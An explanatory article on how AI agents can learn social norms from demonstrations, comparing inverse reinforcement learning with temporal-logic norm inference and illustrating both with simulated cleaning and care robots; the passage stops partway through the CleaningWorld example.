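# Learning Social Norms from Demonstrations and Predicting Norm Violations

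## Norms, demonstrations and sequential tasks

Social norms are the mostly unwritten rules by which a community judges conduct appropriate, required, inappropriate or forbidden. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives examples ranging from rules against theft and promise-breaking to rules about how close to stand in conversation. People learn many of these rules by watching others. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics, mostly since 2015, have tried to build agents that can do the same. The agent receives records of what people did over a series of steps and tries to infer which rules guided them. It must then predict whether its own plans will break those rules, and choose sensibly when it cannot follow them all.

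### What counts as a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) offers a working definition of a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community (i) follow the instruction and (ii) demand that one another follow it. The paper calls the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand. Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, but taking milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody insists that others do the same.

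This definition leaves out punishment, which many social scientists have treated as central to norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites Robert Axelrod, who held that a norm exists where people regularly behave in a certain way and others punish them if they do not, and James Coleman, who identified a norm with a set of sanctions. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) still treats behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. Malle and colleagues agree that violations often lead to sanctions such as criticism or isolation. They leave sanctions out of their definition because one can easily conceive of a community in which nobody has ever needed to sanction anyone to uphold some norm, and it would still be a norm.

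Norms do not seem to require sanctions. People often follow norms even when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught. Sanctions can also be hard to identify, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. A player can punish defection only by defecting in turn, so an observer who sees a defection cannot tell whether it is an offence or a penalty. Still, the views that norms do and do not require sanctions may be closer than they look. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) includes reward and punishment in its definition, but it requires that agents have a means of affecting one another's stakes, and a well-behaved community that never punishes anyone may well have such means. It is sensible for a learner to treat sanctions as evidence that a community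 demands certain behaviour. If the learner treated them as part of what a norm is, it would have to conclude that the most law-abiding communities have the fewest norms.

The first condition is also open to challenge. Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, require only that a significant proportion of a group hold the relevant normative attitudes and that a significant proportion know this. They do not require general conformity. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, a people then close to starvation, shows why one might drop that requirement. Ik hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would see solitary hunting and no sharing, even though a norm of sharing explained why they hunted alone. The two-condition definition handles such cases badly, but it remains useful here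 because most methods for learning from behaviour need people to follow the norm at least some of the time.

Some regular behaviour does not meet the definition of a norm. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri observes that people use umbrellas when it rains whatever their friends or neighbours do. This is a shared custom, since nobody owes it to anybody else to stay dry. A personal goal is even further from being a norm. A woman who runs ten kilometres every morning follows a strict rule of her own, but she does not expect other people to follow it. An observer who saw only a record of her runs could easily mistake the rule for a norm.

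Driving on the right is a less clear case. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, treats it as a convention because drivers need to agree on a side, either side would do, and once others keep right, each driver has an immediate interest in doing the same. Social norms, in her account, typically require people to give something up. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) makes a related distinction, defining norms as conventions reinforced by social regulation or the threat of sanction, and acknowledges that the literature often blurs it. On the two-condition definition, driving on the right is both a convention and a norm, because drivers do demand it of each other. But the fact that everybody keeps right is, by itself, poor evidence of that demand, because fear of a collision would produce the same behaviour.

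Moral prohibitions raise a different problem. In most communities people refrain from gratuitous harm and insist that others do too, so the prohibition meets both conditions. If a community abandoned the prohibition, the norm would be gone, but few would accept that the harm had become permissible. Bicchieri similarly notes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for unpaid dues, but that this kind of excuse does not justify an atrocity. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) accordingly defines a norm as an evaluative judgment of a behaviour and reserves "morality" for objective norms, which may not exist in any population's minds or behaviour. Malle and colleagues' definition is descriptive, so an agent that learns norms in their sense learns what a community does and expects, which can be morally wrong.

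### What an agent needs in order to represent norms

A robot that always joins the back of the queue behaves as the norm requires, but it may not represent the norm. Malle and colleagues say that an agent represents a norm only if it knows that the two conditions hold, and complies with the norm only if it tries to follow the instruction because they hold. They derive several requirements from this demanding standard.

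The agent must distinguish prescriptions, which add a goal to its planning, from prohibitions, which stop it from pursuing one, and permissions, which leave its existing goals unchanged. It must also recognise what context it is in. For each norm, it must estimate how many people obey it and how strongly they demand obedience, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and it must use the strength of demand to decide between conflicting norms. Finally, it must organise its norms, perhaps as a network with the strongest or most widely shared at the core, because checking every possible action against every norm would quickly become unmanageable. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, put most of this into a single record per norm, which contains the community, the context, the action, the prevalence and a "deontic" value (one relating to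 duty) that runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition through 0 for a permission to +1 for the strictest prescription.

Many norms are specific to one context, so an agent that has learned how to behave in a library has learned rather little about how to behave in a restaurant. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. They then took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene. Prohibitions were more often shared between scenes, but 37 of the 80 still appeared in only one.

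### Demonstrations and time

A demonstration is a record of someone acting. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write it as a finite sequence of pairs followed by a last state,

(s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}), s_T,

where each s is the situation at one time step and each a is what the person or machine did in it. The one who acts is the demonstrator and the one who watches is the learner (Kasenberg and Scheutz say "apprentice").

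A record of behavior shows directly whether people follow a rule, but only indirectly whether they demand that others follow it. Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. Only standing in line reflects a norm. Some clues suggest this, since people queue in much the same way, each would rather be served at once, and waiting benefits others. Prohibitions are harder to detect because complying with one usually involves no visible action. Open disapproval is the best evidence that people demand compliance, but it is rarest where compliance is high. For these reasons, Malle and colleagues doubt that observation alone can make an agent competent in norms. They recommend giving the agent a set of known norms at the start, which it then extends and corrects.

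For many norms, the learner needs to see a whole sequence of actions, because a single act does not show whether it was acceptable. Someone who takes a drill from a neighbour's shed has borrowed it if he returns it by Sunday and done something worse if he never does, but the taking looks the same either way. Similarly, a two-second silence is polite if the other person was in the middle of a sentence and pointless otherwise. In a sequential task, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place, and a judgment about a norm may have to wait for later steps.

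### A cleaning robot as a decision process

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) illustrates it with a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares some rooms with a human. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the robot and the human are, how much battery the robot has left, how much damage it has taken, and which rooms contain a mess. The actions include moving, vacuuming, docking, waiting and warning the human about a mess. Vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of battery. Waiting restores three units of battery at the dock and uses one anywhere else.

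The model also needs transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. The same action in the same state can have different results because the human wanders between rooms at random and occasionally makes a new mess. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. MDPs usually also include a reward for each step, but Kasenberg and Scheutz leave it out because their approach uses norms instead.

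A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The simplest kind depends only on the current state. For example, a robot might head for the dock if its battery is low and otherwise clean the nearest mess. Following norms often requires information about the past as well. If the owner asked the robot an hour ago to stay out of the study until noon, the robot cannot infer this from the current positions of robot and dirt. It must either consult its history or store the request in its state. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore allow policies that depend on everything that has happened so far.

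The last component is the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a cost once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and about 0.35 ten steps ahead, and a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Discounting keeps sums over endless tasks finite, and Kasenberg and Scheutz use it when they add up the time steps on which an agent violates a norm. But other things being equal, an agent that discounts prefers a late violation to an early one, and a community might not share that preference.

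### Norms as statements about sequences

To reason about a norm over many steps, the agent needs a language for stating it. Kasenberg and Scheutz use linear temporal logic (LTL). Its basic statements, such as "the robot is talking", are true or false in each state, and its temporal operators describe how their truth may change from one state to the next. In the table, ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

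| Operator | Meaning | Everyday norm | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | now and at every later step | Be quiet in a library | G (inLibrary → quiet) |
| X | at the next step | Return a greeting | G (greeted → X greet) |
| F | now or at some later step | Give back what you borrow | G (borrow → F return) |
| U | the first statement holds until the second does | Do not talk while someone is speaking | G (¬talk U ¬speaking) |

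All four formulas begin with G because a standing rule applies every time the occasion arises. The last one is a single-person version of a norm that Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their robot. It works as intended in ordinary cases. If nobody is speaking, the condition after U already holds and the robot may talk; otherwise, the robot must stay silent until the speaker stops. But on the usual reading of U, the condition after it must eventually hold, so if the human never stopped talking, a robot that stayed silent would still have broken the rule. Small surprises like this are common when translating norms into logic.

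A more serious difficulty is that LTL formulas are true or false of infinite sequences, while every demonstration is finite. One noisy moment in the library shows a violation of the first norm, but no amount of quiet proves that it will hold forever. With the borrowed drill, a finite record can prove neither violation nor permanent compliance, because a borrower who hasn't returned the drill may still do so, and one who has may borrow it again and keep it. Alechina (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, remarks that real obligations would normally come with a time limit. An observer could then detect violations, though still not prove permanent compliance. If the borrower must return the drill within two steps, for example, the formula becomes G (borrow → (X return ∨ X X return)), where ∨ means "or".

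Alechina was replying to Governatori's *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), which argues that LTL may be unsuitable for real-life norms because attempts to formalise a realistic scenario either capture only part of it or lead to paradox. She answers that the paradox comes from reading "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true", which is not required. Her reply seems sound, though limited. An LTL formula describes the sequences in which people keep a norm without stating that anyone ought to keep it, and Kasenberg and Scheutz take every norm on their list to be obligatory. As a result, permissions, which Malle and colleagues wanted an agent to represent, do not fit naturally on such a list, because they cannot be violated.

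Suppose the cleaning robot spends a week in a household and records that people switch off the vacuum cleaner whenever someone takes a phone call. It must first infer what norm, if any, explains this behaviour. If it finds one, it must then predict whether the norm will be kept, given its plan for the afternoon and a human who may pick up the phone at any moment. It must also decide what to do when the norm of quiet conflicts with the norm of a clean house, for example when a long call continues while the floor is filthy and guests are due at six.

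## Norms compared with reward functions

The cleaning robot that has spent a week in a household could look for a reward function instead of a rule. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the robot would look for numbers that make the household's behaviour close to the best available. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent receives rewards and learns how to get more of them, whereas in IRL it sees the behaviour and infers the rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who posed it for control systems in 1964, and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who brought it to MDPs in 2000. The chief difficulty with IRL is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything explains any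 behaviour, since every policy is then optimal. IRL methods therefore add another requirement, typically that the reward should separate the demonstrations as sharply as possible from random behaviour.

IRL appealed to people working on AI ethics because it doesn't require anyone to write down human values in advance. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, objected that social coordination and moral reasoning between people and machines require an architecture that can represent norms explicitly. Kasenberg and Scheutz summarize the critique by saying that people may find a reward function hard to understand and correct, and that some moral and social goals depend on time in ways too complex for a reward function to represent. The second complaint is easier to settle because one can prove or refute it for a given norm and set of states.

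### The argument from history

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, turn that complaint into an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Standard IRL infers a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps on the state that comes next.
2. An agent that maximises such a reward in an MDP never needs to look further back than the current state.
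3. Some norms require different actions in the same state, depending on what happened earlier.
4. So an agent that learns such a norm by standard IRL will sometimes do the wrong thing, however many demonstrations it sees.

The claim about standard IRL is true by definition. The claim that the agent need not consider the past is a basic fact about MDPs. If neither the probabilities nor the rewards to come depend on the past, knowing the past doesn't help the agent choose. (If two actions tie, the agent could use the past to choose between them, but this wouldn't increase its expected reward.) Whether the claim about norms is true depends on what the designers put into the state.

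Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks, including some that don't depend on history. Suppose a robot regularly passes through two rooms and may take a shortcut in either room, or in neither, but not in both. If a reward function makes the three acceptable policies equally good, then taking the shortcut in either room alone leaves the total reward unchanged. Taking both shortcuts therefore leaves it unchanged too, which makes the forbidden policy as good as the others. A Markov reward function can express the rule if the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each is better than the forbidden one.

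### The care robot

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated robot that looks after a sick person. The robot must give care if and only if the patient currently wants it. The patient does not keep repeating this wish, and only signals from time to time that care is welcome or no longer welcome. The last signal stands until the next one. In LTL the norm is

G ((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven))).

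Whenever the patient consents, the norm requires the robot to give care at every step until the patient withdraws consent. Whenever the patient withdraws consent, the robot must give no care until the patient consents again. The norm requires nothing before the patient's first signal.

The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the patient is giving consent now, and whether the patient is withdrawing it now. At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1, but never does both. The robot can either give care or not. In each of 500 trials, a planner that already knew the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. Ng and Russell's original IRL algorithm inferred a reward from these demonstrations, and the resulting policy then ran for another 30 episodes of 30 steps. In every trial, the policy chose the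 wrong action in between 30% and 70% of steps, either giving care that the patient had refused or withholding care that the patient wanted.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing history, since the current state does not include the patient's current wish. But the state does include the robot's last action, so the robot can follow the rule "if there is a signal, do what it asks; otherwise repeat your last action" using only the current state. From the first signal onwards, this rule never breaks the norm. A reward of 1 for each step on which the robot follows the rule, and 0 otherwise, would make the rule the best policy. So in this environment a reward of the standard kind can produce the right behaviour.

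IRL failed here for a different reason. Its reward had six features, one for each possible state, so it could reward the robot for being in a state but not for taking a particular action there. The signals arrive at random whatever the robot does, so its action affects only whether the next state records care. If giving care leads to better-rewarded states from one starting point, it therefore does so from all of them. Such a reward can only favour always giving care, never giving it, or neither. A robot that always or never gave care would be wrong about half the time, with some spread between trials, which fits the reported range.

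The argument from history is sound, though the consent experiment is poor evidence for it. Suppose the example is changed so that the robot must sometimes stop to recharge, and the norm excuses the interruption. When the robot returns, the state records no care at the previous step and no signal now, whether the patient last asked for care or refused it. The norm requires opposite actions in these two cases, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot get both right. The consent experiment also provides no evidence for norm inference, the rival method of working out an explicit rule, because Kasenberg and colleagues did not run that method on this task. They say norm inference could find the formula in principle, but would take a long time to find a norm this complex.

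### Adding the last signal to the state

An advocate of IRL can solve this problem by adding the patient's last signal to the state, so that the reward can depend on it. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but reply that the advocate must be assuming one of three things.

The advocate of reward functions may assume that designers will foresee every fact about the past that could matter morally. Kasenberg and colleagues think this is almost certainly false outside narrow domains, and add that knowing which facts an unknown norm will depend on is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". The designers could instead put the whole history into the state to be safe, but then the number of states is infinite, the agent is never in the same state twice, and it cannot learn from one case what to do in the next. Or the agent could have some mechanism that adds to the state whatever each new norm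 turns out to require, which they say is exactly what norm inference does.

Every LTL formula has a matching automaton, which has finitely many memory settings and updates its setting with each new state. For the consent norm, the relevant settings are "no signal yet", "last signal was consent" and "last signal was withdrawal". Combining the automaton with the original model gives a product MDP, in which each state consists of a situation and a memory setting. The best action in the product MDP again depends only on the current state, because that state includes exactly the history needed to evaluate the norm. Norm inference tests many candidate formulas, each with its own memory settings.

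The reply is strongest against storing everything, but it overstates how much foresight the designers need. A designer can store the last instruction from each person in the house without knowing whether the robot should obey it, ignore it or check with someone else, so the robot still has a norm to learn. A modest general-purpose memory would cover many everyday norms, though designers cannot be sure in advance which ones it would miss.

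The reply also narrows the difference between the two methods to whether the learner can extend the state for itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz score candidate norms by violation cost, the discounted number of steps that would have to be left out of a history for the rest to satisfy the norm. In the product MDP this is a sum of costs, one for each omitted step, so it is effectively a negative reward. Once the state contains the right memory, a reward function can therefore serve the same purpose as the norm. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might also extend the state, such as recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from step to step. They doubt that such networks would be suitable for ethics, because people could not easily interpret what the networks had stored.

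Norm inference also depends on designers, who must supply the propositions, such as consentGiven, from which it builds formulas. Kasenberg and colleagues concede this but reply that IRL usually needs hand-chosen features too. They suggest that neural networks might learn to extract propositions from raw sensor data, with some loss of interpretability. The comparison with IRL is a fair defence of norm inference, but the need for designers to supply propositions weakens their case against adding the last signal to the state. Designers who include consent and its withdrawal among the propositions have already foreseen that consent matters, and remembering the latest signal is a small further step.

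### Looking for norms where there are none

Kasenberg and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, testing norm inference on a demonstrator that followed no norm and simply maximised a reward. The demonstrator moved around a 4-by-4 grid. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random other direction. In each of 50 trials, every cell received a random reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the demonstrator followed the best policy for 30 episodes of 30 steps. The learner had one proposition per cell. It kept every formula that no other formula beat on both simplicity and fit to the behaviour, then planned to satisfy each in turn and collected the resulting reward.

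In many cases the learner earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. This is encouraging, but the task suits the method. In a small grid with fixed rewards, a good policy usually heads for a rewarding cell and stays near it, which a short formula such as "eventually always be in this cell" describes well. A demonstrator that balanced many small gains would be harder to summarise in a rule.

The two experiments form what the paper calls a "normative wager". Norm inference looks like the safer bet because it may still find a useful description of a demonstrator that maximises rewards, whereas IRL may be unable to represent the norms of one that follows them. Kasenberg and colleagues explain why norm inference could work on an agent without norms by drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do: treating it as a collection of atoms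 and molecules (the physical stance), as something designed for a purpose (the design stance), or as an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions (the intentional stance). The intentional stance can yield good predictions even if the thing has no beliefs or desires. They argue that a learner may likewise predict a demonstrator's behaviour well by ascribing a norm to it, whether or not the demonstrator has one.

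The comparison with Dennett supports the case for norms less than Kasenberg and colleagues suggest, because IRL also treats the demonstrator as an agent that wants something. They allow that a reward-maximiser could be said to desire reward, though they hold that it lacks an explicit objective and any memory beyond what its environment stores. That is a reason to ascribe richer goals to a demonstrator, but a goal need not be a norm. The rules the learner found in the grid, like the morning runner's, predict behaviour well, but no community endorses them.

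### A known reward with hidden constraints

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning falls between the two methods. It assumes that the purpose of a task is often easy to state, but the limits on how to pursue it are not. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, divide a task into "do this" and "do not do that". The designer supplies a reward for the first part, and the learner infers the second from demonstrations. In their example, an agent should reach its goal quickly and can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is shorter, but the expert takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower one. The learner has no information about the lion, but it infers from the expert's detour, which gives up reward, that something must rule out the shorter route.

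Scobee and Sastry had given this reasoning a precise form. They assume that, without constraints, a demonstrator follows a trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ) = e^{R(ξ)} / Z,

where R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory and Z is the sum of e^{R(ξ)} over all possible trajectories. Better trajectories are more likely, but the demonstrator need not be perfect. A constraint removes some trajectories from the sum, which makes each of the others more probable. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration. Suppose that an unconstrained traveller would take the lower bridge nine times in ten. Five demonstrations that all use the upper bridge would then have a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the lower bridge is forbidden, their probability is 1.

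Taken literally, this criterion would forbid everything the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when another barely improves the fit. They first learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also inferred three constraints that did not exist. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom right corner would rarely make that move even without the ban.

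Scobee and Sastry's method can detect a prohibition even though compliance involves no visible action, which is an advance on counting what people do. But it can do so only if people had something to gain by breaking the prohibition, and it cannot tell why they held back. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates beyond 4 m/s² because its engine cannot. The method treats both limits as the same kind of constraint. It also requires every demonstration to comply, because a single violation rules out the constraint it breaks, whereas real norms persist despite many violations.

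Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of simple constraints with a neural network that predicts whether an action is permissible in a state, which let them handle continuous movement and reuse what the network had learned. They trained it on a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of a certain region, then applied the learned constraint to a robot of a different shape and to the original robot with two legs disabled. Both did as well as an expert. The constraints learned by two simpler methods transferred badly. They forbade so much that the robots broke no constraints but got less reward than a robot that ignored the constraints.

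Neither paper affects the argument from history, since their constraints, like standard rewards, depend only on the current state and action, as was still usual in late 2026. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) improves on earlier methods by needing no examples of forbidden behaviour. Its learner builds a model of how the robot moves, tries small variations on each demonstration inside the model, and treats those that would have earned more reward as probably forbidden. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the true forbidden areas, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier method, even though that method also had data from agents that might have broken the constraint. But the main method still assumes that the reward is known,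 and it could not learn a constraint such as "not until the patient agrees" unless the state already recorded the agreement.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) keeps the known reward but expresses the constraints as temporal-logic formulas. In one task, an agent crossing a plane must always avoid red areas and must avoid blue areas until it has reached a green one. The learner repeatedly finds a formula that the demonstrations satisfy but its earlier policies violate, then trains a new policy, in a product MDP, to maximise reward under that formula. Cho and colleagues compared it on four tasks with three methods whose constraints ignore history and two forms of IRL that split behaviour into stages. In new layouts, all but one of these other methods violated the true constraint in more than 85.9% of episodes, and the exception often satisfied it by getting stuck at the start. This is much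 better evidence for the argument from history than the consent experiment. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it still violated the constraint in 63.3% of episodes on one of them, inserting a peg into a shallow hole. Most of those violations were slight, and Cho and colleagues attribute them partly to a training method that lets reward outweigh the constraint in new settings.

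### Agents that take in long histories

Many current AI agents, including those built on language models, choose each action using a long record of earlier instructions, actions and results. Their current state is in effect the whole record, so they can in principle follow a norm that depends on the patient's last signal. Kasenberg and colleagues' warning that an agent never sees the same history twice applies to a learner that treats every history as a separate case, whereas a neural network can treat similar histories alike. The argument from history is therefore weak for such a model, provided that the signal is still in the record and that training also took the record into account. If the reward depends only on the latest step, it gives the model no incentive to use its memory to follow the norm.

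An agent may not learn to rely on the right fact even when the record contains it. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. The care robot shows how a learner could go wrong even with simple data. In flawless demonstrations, "follow the last signal" and "repeat the last action unless there is a new signal" produce the same action at every step after the first signal, so a model with access to the full record could learn either rule. The rules differ only after a mistake. If the robot once fails to give care that the patient has asked for, the repeating rule will make it keep withholding that care until the next signal, which takes five steps on average.

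Norm inference faces the same ambiguity, since both rules can be written as LTL formulas. But a person can read a formula, see that the robot has learned to copy itself, and correct it. With a neural network, someone would first have to suspect the fault and then devise a test for it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, argues more generally that learning by trial and error or from large amounts of data doesn't guarantee what the system has learned, including which norms take priority when they conflict. A language model can output a rule when prompted, but that output is also behaviour, and the model may not act on the rule.

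Some learned formulas are easier to read than others. In a task with red, green and blue areas, Cho and colleagues' learner recovered a rule close to the true one, with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081 instead of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. In a different task, the agent had to visit red, green and blue in that order, and the learner produced a formula with one "until" nested inside another. Trajectories that satisfied this formula broke the true rule 18.5% of the time, and few people would see why from reading the formula.

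The main remaining difference in principle between explicit norms and models that take in long histories is probably how easily people can inspect them. They may also differ in practice in how much they can learn from a few demonstrations. Cho and colleagues needed only 20 to 100 demonstrations per task, but they did not test a large model that conditions on the whole record, so their results do not show which approach would need fewer.

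## Inferring a rule from one demonstrator's behaviour

In 2017 Kasenberg and Scheutz treated norm inference as a search over LTL formulas, scoring each candidate on its length and on how well it fits the demonstrations. Fit is harder to define than length, because people sometimes break rules they generally follow, and bad luck can make someone break a rule they are trying hard to keep.

### Violation cost

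One could give a history a 0 if it keeps the rule and a 1 if it doesn't. But then a robot that leaves the room dirty for a minute would do as badly on "always clean" as a robot that never cleans at all. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore use violation cost, which grows with the number of steps one would have to leave out. Let τ be an infinite history, φ a formula, and τ \ N the history without the time steps in the set N. The violation cost is

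Viol_φ(τ) = min Σ_{t ∈ N} γᵗ,

where the minimum runs over all sets N for which τ \ N satisfies φ.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, steps are numbered from 0, and the room is dirty only at steps 1 and 3. "Always clean" is true only if both dirty steps are left out, so the violation cost is 0.9 + 0.9³ = 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629.

When a history can be repaired in more than one way, the violation cost is the lowest cost among the possible repairs. For example, if the norm is to return a greeting at the next step, a robot that is greeted at step 0 and replies at step 2 violates it. Leaving out the silent step 1 puts the greeting and the reply next to each other, at a cost of 0.9. Leaving out the greeting would also work but has a cost of 1, so the violation cost is 0.9.

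Because the penalty for breaking a rule can vary in size, the method can still infer a rule that the demonstrator breaks a few times. This is an advantage over Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference, in which a single violation eliminated the constraint.

### Counting a step or skipping it

Nobody could try every set of steps in an infinite history, so Kasenberg and Scheutz compute the cost with the automaton that matches the formula. For "always clean" the automaton needs two memory settings, "unbroken" and "broken". A dirty step moves it to "broken", and it never gets out. For returning a borrowed drill, the settings are "nothing owed" and "drill owed", and the automaton accepts a history that comes back to "nothing owed" again and again forever. (Automata of this type, called Rabin automata, judge an infinite history by which settings recur forever and which eventually stop recurring.)

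Kasenberg and Scheutz run this automaton inside a product MDP, as with the care robot, and add a choice at every step. Once the new situation is visible, the agent either counts it, in which case the automaton updates as usual, or skips it, in which case the automaton stays where it was and the agent pays 1. For a policy π, the expected violation cost V from situation s and memory setting q satisfies

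V(s, q) = Σ_a π(a | s, q) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′)},

where q′ is the setting that the automaton reaches by reading s′. The first term in the braces is the price of skipping and the second is the price of counting.

As it stands, the agent could count every dirty step for free. Kasenberg and Scheutz prevent this by giving the largest possible cost, 1/(1 − γ), to every product state from which no future can satisfy the rule. With γ = 0.9 that is 10. If the next step is dirty, counting it leads to "broken" and costs 0.9 × 10 = 9, whereas skipping it costs 1 plus 0.9 times whatever violations follow. Skipping is much cheaper for a robot that will soon have the room clean for good. (Kasenberg and Scheutz use the same device when an agent must suspend one of several norms.)

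### Comparison with random behaviour

The formula "always true" has zero violation cost on every demonstration but explains nothing, like the all-zero reward in IRL, so a low violation cost is not enough to justify choosing a rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore subtract the violation cost that an agent choosing its actions at random would incur in the same environment. Lower scores are better, and a rule scores below zero only if the demonstrator kept it better than the random agent would. If random behaviour would have a violation cost of 6 on "always clean", that rule scores 1.629 − 6 = −4.371 on the demonstration above, while "always true" scores 0 − 0 = 0.

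This comparison needs a model of the environment, including all the transition probabilities, which Kasenberg and Scheutz assume the learner has. They also need the model because LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, while demonstrations are finite. They assume that the demonstrator acts randomly after the last recorded step. As they say, this is probably false, but assuming continued good behaviour would make every candidate rule look better than the evidence warrants.

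The second score is the number of symbols in the formula. If two formulas separate the demonstrations from random behaviour equally well, the shorter is preferable because people can read it more easily. Penalising length also reduces the risk of overfitting. Without a penalty, the search could keep adding clauses until the formula described one recorded afternoon step by step and was useless for any other.

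As in the grid experiment, Kasenberg and Scheutz's program returns every formula that no other beats on both fit and length, rather than using a fixed trade-off between the two. It finds candidates by genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates a population of formulas, favouring those that score well. Kasenberg and Scheutz used a population of 100 over 50 generations, searched only for formulas beginning with "always", and repeated each search 20 times.

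### What happened and what the demonstrator attempted

There are two ways to calculate the cost of a demonstration. State-based scoring looks only at the situations that occurred, finds the cheapest set of steps to skip, and adds the random continuation. Action-based scoring also uses the demonstrator's choices. It notes which actions the demonstrator took in each product state, builds a policy that picks at random among those actions, and computes the expected violation cost of that policy. (Where the demonstrator was never seen, the policy picks among everything available.)

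SlimChance, the first of two test environments, has a good state, a bad state and two actions. Trying leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad state. Not trying always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator's rule was "always good", so it tried at every step, and it reached the good state once across three demonstrations of ten actions each.

State-based scoring returned "always false", a rule that nothing can satisfy, in 18 of 20 runs, and the true rule, "always good", in the other two. The two formulas are equally short and got nearly the same score. Without the actions, a demonstrator who almost always fails to reach the good state looks much like one who cannot reach it. Action-based scoring returned the true rule in all 20 runs. Always trying to reach the good state produces it twice as often as choosing actions at random, which lowers the expected cost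 of "always good", but no choice of actions lowers the expected cost of "always false".

In five of the 20 runs, however, action-based scoring returned both the true rule and "always, good now or at the next step", which is longer but fitted about twice as well, with a score of −0.94 against −0.46. It fitted better because every success satisfies this looser rule at two steps, the successful one and the one before. In those runs, a designer who cared more about fit than length would have picked the wrong rule, even though the environment had only two states and two actions.

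Intentions matter similarly for social norms. A guest who leaves on time but is delayed by a traffic accident has not shown that punctuality is optional. But a learner can account for the guest's intention only if it has information about what the guest did and how likely that was to work. Kasenberg and Scheutz's learner has both, but they would be hard to obtain outside a simulation.

### The vacuum cleaner's rule

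The other test environment, CleaningWorld, has 77 states and a robot that can vacuum, dock, undock, wait, or, once its battery is flat, do nothing. The demonstrator followed the rule G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), which roughly means "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". It started with five units of dirt and three of battery. It vacuumed twice, docked, waited and undocked, then repeated the sequence, which left one unit of dirt. The environment is deterministic, so all three demonstrations were identical.

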